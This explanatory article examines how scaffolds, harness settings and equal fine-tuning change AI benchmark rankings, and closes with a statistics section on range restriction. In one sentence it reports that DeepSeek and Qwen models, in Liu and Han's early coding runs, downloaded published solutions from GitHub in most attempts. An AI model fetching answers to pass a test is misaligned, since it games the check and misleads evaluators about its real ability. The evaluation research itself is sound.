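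Starace predicted in advance that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's three models, this held for the easier questions but not the harder ones. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6, and 3 for Opus 4.7, the most capable. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. There, Opus rose from 56 percent with ReAct to 84 percent with planner-actor-rater, while Haiku gained 19 points from the same change, so the gap between the two models widened by about 9 points. Opus also benefited more than most of the other models in a statistical analysis using log-odds, so the percentage scale alone does not explain the result.

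These figures leave out attempts that crashed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the crashes count as wrong answers, the difference for Opus on the harder questions falls from 28 points to 14. Either choice could distort the comparison, because counting the crashes penalizes the scaffolds for a fault in the service, and leaving them out may change the mix of questions.

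ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. The two scaffolds with the same tools gave Opus nearly the same estimated benefit, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, so the tools may account for much of the difference. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning off, although many people turn it on.

A gap can widen because the weaker model gets worse. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6 percent with planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its best scaffold, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent, its best result on those questions. Perhaps a plan written before seeing any evidence hurts a weak model more than it helps. Using this scaffold for every model would make the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.5 more than 20 points wider than using the scaffold that suited Haiku best.

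### Comparing finished scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding scaffolds outperform its own, as many people expect because companies have put so much work into them. It tested Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its Claude models, and Codex, which OpenAI builds for its own models. METR normally uses ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose an action at each step, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

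METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, and of GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe. It then bootstrapped the results, redrawing its sample many times at random, and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

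METR tested whether a lack of tokens had held Claude Code back by raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. The better explanation may be that Anthropic and OpenAI designed Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work. In METR's automated runs, GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after its approach had turned out badly.

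METR compared Claude Code and Codex with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed better for each model. Its preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The bootstrap percentages show how uncertain the ranking is, but they do not rule out a moderate difference in time horizon. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might improve the results with Claude Code and Codex.

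Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success but very large ones in cost. They ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. All the scaffolds received nearly the same instructions, and each attempt had a 15-minute limit.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Gap between models | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
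|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 10 points | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 4 points | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 4 points | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

For a single model, changing the scaffold moved the success rate by 0 to 8 points. The gap between the two models was 10 points with Goose and 4 with each of the other two scaffolds, a difference of three tasks out of 50. That is too small to interpret, because the solved-task counts in the paper's tables of successes and failures differ by one or two in four of the six combinations of model and scaffold.

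OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, a difference much too large to be chance. It took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference arose within each turn, although some may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. On tasks they failed, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time, so a longer time limit might have helped one scaffold more than another.

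None of these comparisons shows how much the score would have changed if the evaluator had repeated the same run. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating some runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real faults in software. Liu and Han separated the 45 tasks that annotators had rated hardest from 445 others.

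On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically flipped 13 percent of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching the scaffold also flipped 13 percent, while switching the model flipped 26 percent. If a scaffold were reliably better on certain tasks, it should have done better on those same tasks in both runs. Liu and Han tested this with two of the models and found no sign of such a pattern. Averaged over all seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

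Large effects did appear in particular combinations. Here are the success rates from the first runs of three models on the 445 tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9% |

With Claude Code, Qwen3.8-27B leads the other Qwen model by 8.5 points and trails DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 4.5. Switching the scaffold to OpenCode narrows the lead to 3.5 points and widens the deficit to 12.8, because the switch mainly lowers Qwen3.8-27B's score.

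The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen3.8-27B reached this limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and the number of successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase supports this explanation but was not statistically significant.

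The effect of a scaffold did not carry over reliably from one model or set of tasks to another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the other 445. The effect of turning off reasoning also varied with the scaffold. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks, it lowered the score by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points with the other scaffolds, although with only 45 tasks some of that may be chance.

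*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyzes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. Switching to the specialized scaffold usually raised accuracy, and in the best cases it gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

The effect of switching scaffolds on the gaps between models depended on the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialized scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching helped some models and hurt others. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.17, which means about 58 percent of model pairs kept the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the rankings largely agreed. On the hard version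 of CORE-Bench, models that ranked higher with Claude Code tended to rank lower with the benchmark's own scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in their data than the choice of model. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then checked whether adding the scaffold or the model improved the prediction more. More capable models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for cost removes some of the difference between models. The result therefore applies to performance at a given cost, and doesn't show that changing the scaffold usually matters more than changing the model when cost is not a constraint.

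### Why the results differ so much

The answer depends most on the baseline. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds that already worked well, and Liu and Han used three mature scaffolds that could all edit files and run code, though in different ways. A better design can add little when the baseline is already this capable. By contrast, *AI4AI at Test-Time* used a model with no scaffold as its baseline. The baseline in Gundlach and colleagues' data was a general-purpose scaffold that requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. They point out that a baseline without tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look even better.

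This also helps explain why Claude Code performed exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in their tests but no better than ReAct in METR's. The two comparisons used different baselines and tasks, so Claude Code may be a strong scaffold without being better than every simple one.

A faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark can make the scaffold look weak. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those answers. Internet access can instead make a system look stronger than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71 percent of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access.

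Chance also creates apparent differences, especially when a study reports the distance between the best and worst scaffold. If three scaffolds are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best and worst scores will still be about 5 points apart on average. With six such scaffolds, the average distance is nearly 8 points. Starace's gaps between scaffolds are also distances between the best and worst. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more, but it may have produced much of the 4- and 6-point gaps for GPT-5.5.

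A comparison on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. A comparison on their 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. In one run on the larger set, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the other run, the two were within 0.2 points. A study with only the significant run would have reported a difference that the other run did not reproduce.

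The evidence suggests that complete, well-connected coding scaffolds usually give similar success rates on average. Large differences appear when a scaffold lacks something the task needs or fits a particular model badly. Token use can differ greatly even when success rates are close. Under a fixed budget, this makes success rates differ too, because the scaffold that uses more tokens reaches the limit sooner.

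### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on how a scaffold handles memory. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, not just on whether it succeeds.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. Five days after the record, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the scaffold for its model's low score. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the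 conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of deleting the beginning. With these settings, the model's score on the games that ARC Prize has published rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

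The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But OpenAI used the public set of games, while the Opus 5 score comes from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so the comparison probably favors it.

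In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000.

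| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The right-hand column shows a clear ceiling effect. The highest and lowest scores are 45 points apart with the Standard harness but 3 points apart with the Provider Adapter, and the maximum setting no longer comes first. With the Provider Adapter, the games are too easy to show whether reasoning effort matters, so the small gap is not evidence that it hardly matters.

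Comparing models run on different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, a gap of 92 points. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7. With that harness for both models, the gap is still a large 55 points. The other 37 points came from giving only Astra the better harness.

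Nobody has published a matching Provider Adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games, so the gap between Sol and Astra, each with its best set-up, is unknown. The available figures suggest it would be wider than 55 points. At maximum effort, retaining the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games, and the Provider Adapter raised Astra's by 36 points on the semi-private games, even though Astra was close to the ceiling. This would fit the idea that a stronger model makes better use of the same help, but the two tests used different games and somewhat different software.

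ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare companies, and believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI objects that the official set-up takes away memory its models are trained to use. On that view, using the same set-up for every model isn't neutral, because it may lower one company's scores much more than another's. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its experiment and ARC Prize's later test both found a large effect.

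The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told OpenAI in a reply that he would exclude scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every customer can use, provided the evaluator reports them and the cost. He acknowledged that this could create a parity problem between companies. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores from both harnesses.

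The earlier invented systems, with abilities of 1 and 0, show why neither policy settles the question. Suppose scaffold P adds 2 only to the weaker system, while scaffold Q adds 2 only to the stronger.

| Set-up | Stronger system | Weaker system | Stronger system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| P for both | 73.1% | 88.1% | −15.0 points |
| Q for both | 95.3% | 50.0% | 45.3 points |
| The better scaffold for each | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 points |

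Each of the first two rows treats the systems identically, but a different system scores higher in each. Testing with a shared scaffold shows which system works better in that scaffold, which is what a company needs to know if it has already built its software and wants to choose a model to put in it. The last row shows what each system can do. Gundlach and colleagues likewise recommend fixing the scaffold that people will use when the aim is to predict performance in deployment. To measure maximum capability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

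Taking the best result can also raise a system's score through luck or extra engineering effort. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A model tested with three scaffolds therefore has an advantage over a model tested with one. A company with a large engineering team can also tune its scaffold for months, while a smaller competitor submits the one it already has.

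Evaluators can reduce both problems by trying the same number of scaffolds on every model, choosing between them on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. *AI4AI at Test-Time* came close to this. Each builder had the same 195 practice questions and wrote a separate scaffold for each model, so the two models received equal effort without sharing a design. Giving every model the same fine-tuning is another way to try to treat them equally. But equal effort is hard to define when the people or models doing the work have seen more of one system than another. A builder that has seen thousands of examples of how one company's models behave may write a better scaffold for them in the same number of attempts.

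## Do rankings change when every model gets the same fine-tuning?

Giving every model the same fine-tuning changes rankings considerably and makes the rankings from different benchmarks more alike. Without it, score differences reflect both capability and familiarity with test-like material, because some developers train their models on much more of that material than others do.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this kind of practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions paired with answers in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly based on benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as acceptable,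 or at least unavoidable.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) is more critical of developers who deliberately train on benchmark datasets, treating this as manipulation of the leaderboard. In its mathematical model, a developer chooses which benchmarks to train for and how intensively to train for each. The cost of preparing for a benchmark is the same however far the AI model climbs, so the best strategy is to train as intensively as possible for every benchmark chosen. A developer who did this would prepare thoroughly for some tests and not at all for others, so its AI model's rank would vary from test to test for reasons unrelated to general ability.

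### Newer models lose their lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report practices like those above. To compare models at equal training computation, they fitted this equation to the scores:

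score = chance + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *C* is the computation used in the first round of training, and *c* is the value of log *C* below which models only guess. α is how fast scores rise with computation above that point. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning. Individual models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16.

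To check that practice could produce a lead of this size, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a group of older models and compared them with the original versions. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' natural lead. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment changed only the form of the questions. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models were within about a point of each other. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, where the model sees lettered options and answers with a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring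 MMLU by the probability of each answer nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on that test. Much of that lead therefore came from skill at answering lettered questions rather than from greater knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the 600,000 examples may also have taught the models some mathematics. The newer models could solve more of the problems when they were released, but the older ones could catch up with a modest amount of training. Whether the original 19-point lead was a difference in preparation or capability depends on whether capability is defined to include what a model can quickly learn.

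Equal fine-tuning also makes models equally prepared only if the benefit of practice levels off. Suppose one model has already seen 50,000 similar questions and another has seen none. If both then see 100,000 more, the first has still seen 50,000 more, so the comparison is fair only if those extra questions no longer make much difference. The lead on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared, which suggests that the benefit had leveled off there.

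The newer models kept some of their lead when the researchers tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. The lead almost vanished on two of them, but on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fine-tuning reduced it only from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This suggests that the mismatch in format accounted for part of the remaining lead, though the newer models may also have a real advantage.

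### The same preparation on 24 benchmarks

Uneven preparation might also explain why benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this in four steps:

1. They chose 24 benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples. Most are multiple choice. Only on GSM8K and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, does the model write its own answer.
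2. They chose 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, and others had already received training to follow instructions.
3. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 of its training examples. They tried three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.
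4. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning, and calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically put 76 percent of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88 percent afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

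NQ-Open changed the most. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. On NQ-Open, Qwen1.5-14B, one of the largest models in the study, rose from about 50th of 61 to about 14th after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it ranked next to a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, perhaps simply because it wrote its answers in an unsuitable form.

Reducing differences in preparation can raise the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose models' general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and affects both benchmarks equally. Preparation adds differences with a standard deviation of 8 points on each benchmark, and a model's preparation for one is unrelated to its preparation for the other. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 10² / (10² + 8²) = 0.61. If fine-tuning halves the differences in preparation to 4 points, the correlation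 rises to 10² / (10² + 4²) = 0.86, although general capability has not changed.

However, if the same models are well prepared for both benchmarks, preparation raises the correlation, and removing it can lower agreement. This may explain the two pairs that did not improve, both of which involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its tau fell from 0.72 to 0.59 with CommonsenseQA and from 0.74 to 0.67 with MathQA.

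### Other reasons why agreement might rise

Part of the improvement could have come from adding solved examples to the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the untuned models' prompts had none. With five examples, the average tau was 0.61, so prompting alone achieved more than a third of the improvement. Fine-tuning still produced higher agreement on 89 percent of benchmark pairs. Agreement therefore rose with elicitation strength, from no examples to five examples to fine-tuning.

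Chance differences between closely matched models also lower the agreement between rankings. When Zhang and colleagues counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties, fine-tuning still raised the average tau from 0.58 to 0.77, a slightly smaller improvement than without this adjustment. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, where chance matters less, tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Chance in the test results therefore explains little of the improvement.

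Fine-tuning might also have increased the spread of scores. *STRABLE* (2026), a paper about machine learning on data tables, derives the general result that rankings from two independent benchmarks of equal size agree more when the models are further apart and the measurements are less noisy. Models that are all guessing end up in an almost random order. If fine-tuning lifts them to different levels, the rankings can agree more even if the models were equally unprepared before.

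The earlier experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show this floor effect on MMLU. Before fine-tuning, older models scored near chance unless their training had used more than about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of training computation explained 63 percent of the variance before fine-tuning and 95 percent afterwards. Zhang and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of scores before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement they found came from wider spread and how much from more equal preparation.

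A more serious objection is that the fine-tuning may have created the agreement. If every benchmark now partly measures how well a model responds to the same training procedure, the rankings will look alike for that reason. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. They used Wikipedia articles, questions from the website StackExchange and summaries of scientific papers, all from 2025, after every model in the study had been released.

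Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average tau of 0.78. The new rankings therefore reflect something already present in these models. The evidence is weaker for instruction-tuned models, where the average tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They left out the Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably.

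### How much of the variation one number can capture

Principal component analysis can show whether many scores largely measure the same thing. For the five invented models from earlier, we can express each mathematics and programming score as a number of standard deviations from that test's average, then plot each model with mathematics on one axis and programming on the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most. The second is at right angles to it and accounts for the remaining variation.

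When two tests have a positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + *r*)/2. For the invented models, *r* is 0.94 and the share is 97 percent, so one number per model captures nearly all the variation in the two columns. If the tests were unrelated, the share would be 50 percent.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to all 61 models' scores on all 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the first component's share of the variance from 70 to 86 percent and reduced the second's from 13 to 7 percent. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share would be (1 + 23*r*)/24, and the increase would mean that *r* rose from about 0.69 to 0.85. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74 to 93 percent.

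Zhang and colleagues conclude that one underlying factor dominates what models can achieve after fine-tuning, and that many of the other differences between untuned models come from uneven exposure to the tasks. A model's score on this factor also rises with its training computation. This does not prove that the factor is a single ability, because knowledge, arithmetic and reading could be separate abilities that all improve as models become larger and train on more data. Training computation varies almost 6,000-fold among the models with published figures, so anything that improves with computation will appear as part of a strong common factor.

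### Models of similar size still rank differently

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper repeats the comparison for narrower sets of models. These are the average Kendall's tau values between benchmarks.

| Models compared | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
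| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Llama family | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gemma family | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement in every group of similar-sized models, but none reached the full set's 0.76. Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to be lower within groups because the models differ mainly in training computation, and grouping them by size removes much of that variation. In the invented example, if the standard deviation of capability falls from 10 points to 4 while the remaining differences in preparation stay at 4, the correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.50.

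After fine-tuning, the Pythia models ranked very consistently across benchmarks, but the Yi models' rankings still differed from one benchmark to another. Training the largest Pythia model took about 170 times as much computation as training the smallest, with the same amount of text for every model. Among the Yi models, training computation varies less than twofold, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain the low agreement between benchmarks.

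After fine-tuning, the first principal component captured 90 percent of the variance in the Llama models' scores, but tau, which measures rank agreement, was only 0.65. Large gaps between small and large models contribute most of the variance, while tau gives every pair equal weight, including pairs of nearly equal models. The Llama set contains several of these pairs, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

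Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put about 64 percent of pairs in the same order, which is not much better than chance. Anyone choosing among these models would greatly overestimate how well one benchmark's ranking carries over to another if they relied on the figure for all 61 models. However, each group is small, so its figure is imprecise.

### Where the method can be used

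The choice of benchmarks probably favored fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve on them after fine-tuning. They dropped a sixth, Paws-EN, because it ranked models before fine-tuning in the opposite direction from almost all the other benchmarks, which they attributed to an unusual prompt. Each decision is defensible, but the improvement in 274 of 276 pairs applies only to benchmarks that passed this selection. The study also left out seven benchmarks on which models write their answers, because they were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models.

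All the models were released before 2025 and had at most 14 billion parameters, and the tasks did not involve scaffolds, tools or long token budgets. The study therefore doesn't show whether equal fine-tuning would make rankings of today's strongest agents more consistent.

The quality of the fine-tuning also matters. In the July 2025 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings throughout. The average tau rose from 0.51 to 0.74, and 95 percent of benchmark pairs improved. In the final version, they chose the best of three learning rates for each model, and 99 percent of pairs improved. In both versions they trained only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that this may not have fully prepared the models.

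Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation. In the earlier study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could offset some of this computation by using fewer benchmarks, since the ranking on one benchmark would better predict the rankings on others. That argument is weaker for models of similar size.

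Many commercial providers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily, and many recent benchmarks come without training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the second problem with a method that needs no separate training set. The method trains each model on one randomly chosen example, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. It made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA more similar, much as ordinary fine-tuning had. But the models train on the same questions used to score them, so the results may be less informative about performance on new questions.

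Even where equal fine-tuning is possible, it measures something different from an ordinary test. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning its performance after task-specific preparation, from its out-of-the-box performance, and they recommend measuring both. Qwen1.5-14B ranks about 50th on NQ-Open out of the box and about 14th after fine-tuning. The first rank is more relevant to a company that wants to use the model for factual questions without further training, and the second to a company that plans to fine-tune it on similar questions.

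## Why can a narrow spread of scores weaken a correlation?

A correlation between a trait and an outcome depends on the share of the outcome's variation that goes along with the trait. When the models in a study differ less in the trait, the variation that goes along with it shrinks, but the variation from other causes usually stays the same. The correlation then falls, even if the trait matters as much as before. This probably happened in the groups of similar-sized models in Zhang and colleagues' study.

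Suppose benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Across all models, differences in computation give the scores a standard deviation of 8 points. Everything else, such as the quality of the training data and luck in the test, adds differences with a standard deviation of 6 points. If these other factors are unrelated to computation, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 8² + 6² = 100, so the scores have a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the logarithm of computation and score is 8/10 = 0.8.

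In a sample where computation varies half as much, it contributes 4 points and everything else still contributes 6. The scores' standard deviation is √(4² + 6²) = 7.2, and the correlation falls to 4/7.2 = 0.55. If computation varies a quarter as much, the correlation is 2/6.3 = 0.32.

A narrow spread of scores weakens a correlation only when differences due to the trait shrink more than variation from other sources. Halving every score would not change the correlation, because both would shrink by half.

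The same reasoning gives a general formula, which psychologists call Thorndike's Case 2. Let *R* be the correlation over the full range, *r* the correlation in the narrower sample, and *u* the trait's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation over the full range. Then

*r* = *Ru* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²)

The numerator is the trait's reduced contribution, and the denominator is the outcome's new standard deviation, which combines that contribution with everything else.

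| Correlation over the full range | *u* = 0.75 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

*Restricted Range*, a statistics teaching page, describes 147 people in physically demanding jobs whose arm strength and grip strength correlated at 0.63. Among the 73 with the strongest grip, the correlation was 0.47.

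### Selecting on the trait or on the outcome

The formula holds only if the outcome rises in a straight line with the trait, the scatter around that line is equally wide everywhere, and the trait alone determines which models are in the sample. Even then, it holds only on average. For the five invented models from earlier, it predicts that dropping A and E lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.84. The actual correlation was 0.72, because three models can easily scatter more widely around the line than the full set does.

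Under these conditions, narrowing the spread weakens the correlation but doesn't change the slope of the line. Here are nine invented models, three of each size.

| Parameters | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 68, 74, 80 | 74 |
| 10 billion | 78, 84, 90 | 84 |
| 100 billion | 88, 94, 100 | 94 |

Each tenfold increase in size adds 10 points on average. We can narrow the spread in three ways and fit a new line each time.

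| Data | Points per tenfold increase in size | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 10.0 | 0.86 |
| Without the 1-billion models | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Only models scoring 80 or more | 7.0 | 0.80 |
| All nine, but no score can exceed 90 | 7.7 | 0.83 |

Dropping the smallest models removes all the scores at that size, good and bad, and doesn't change the average scores at the other sizes, so the line through them keeps its slope. Keeping only scores of 80 or more flattens the line, because the only 1-billion-parameter model left is the one that did unusually well for its size, which raises the low end. A leaderboard that lists only the best models selects on the outcome in the same way.

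The last row shows censoring, where every model stays in the data but the scale cuts off some scores. If a tenth of the questions had wrong answer keys, for example, no model could score above 90, which would pull down the high end of the line.

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, use 5,000 simulated people, with a correlation of 0.60 between a trait and an outcome, to show that the effect of selection depends on which variable is used to select. Keeping the half with the highest trait values lowered the correlation to 0.40 and left the slope unchanged, while keeping the half with the best outcomes lowered the correlation to 0.41 and also flattened the slope. Selecting on a third variable that correlated at 0.90 with the trait also lowered the correlation to 0.41 and flattened the slope, and a somewhat narrower spread was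 the only sign of this selection in the plotted data.

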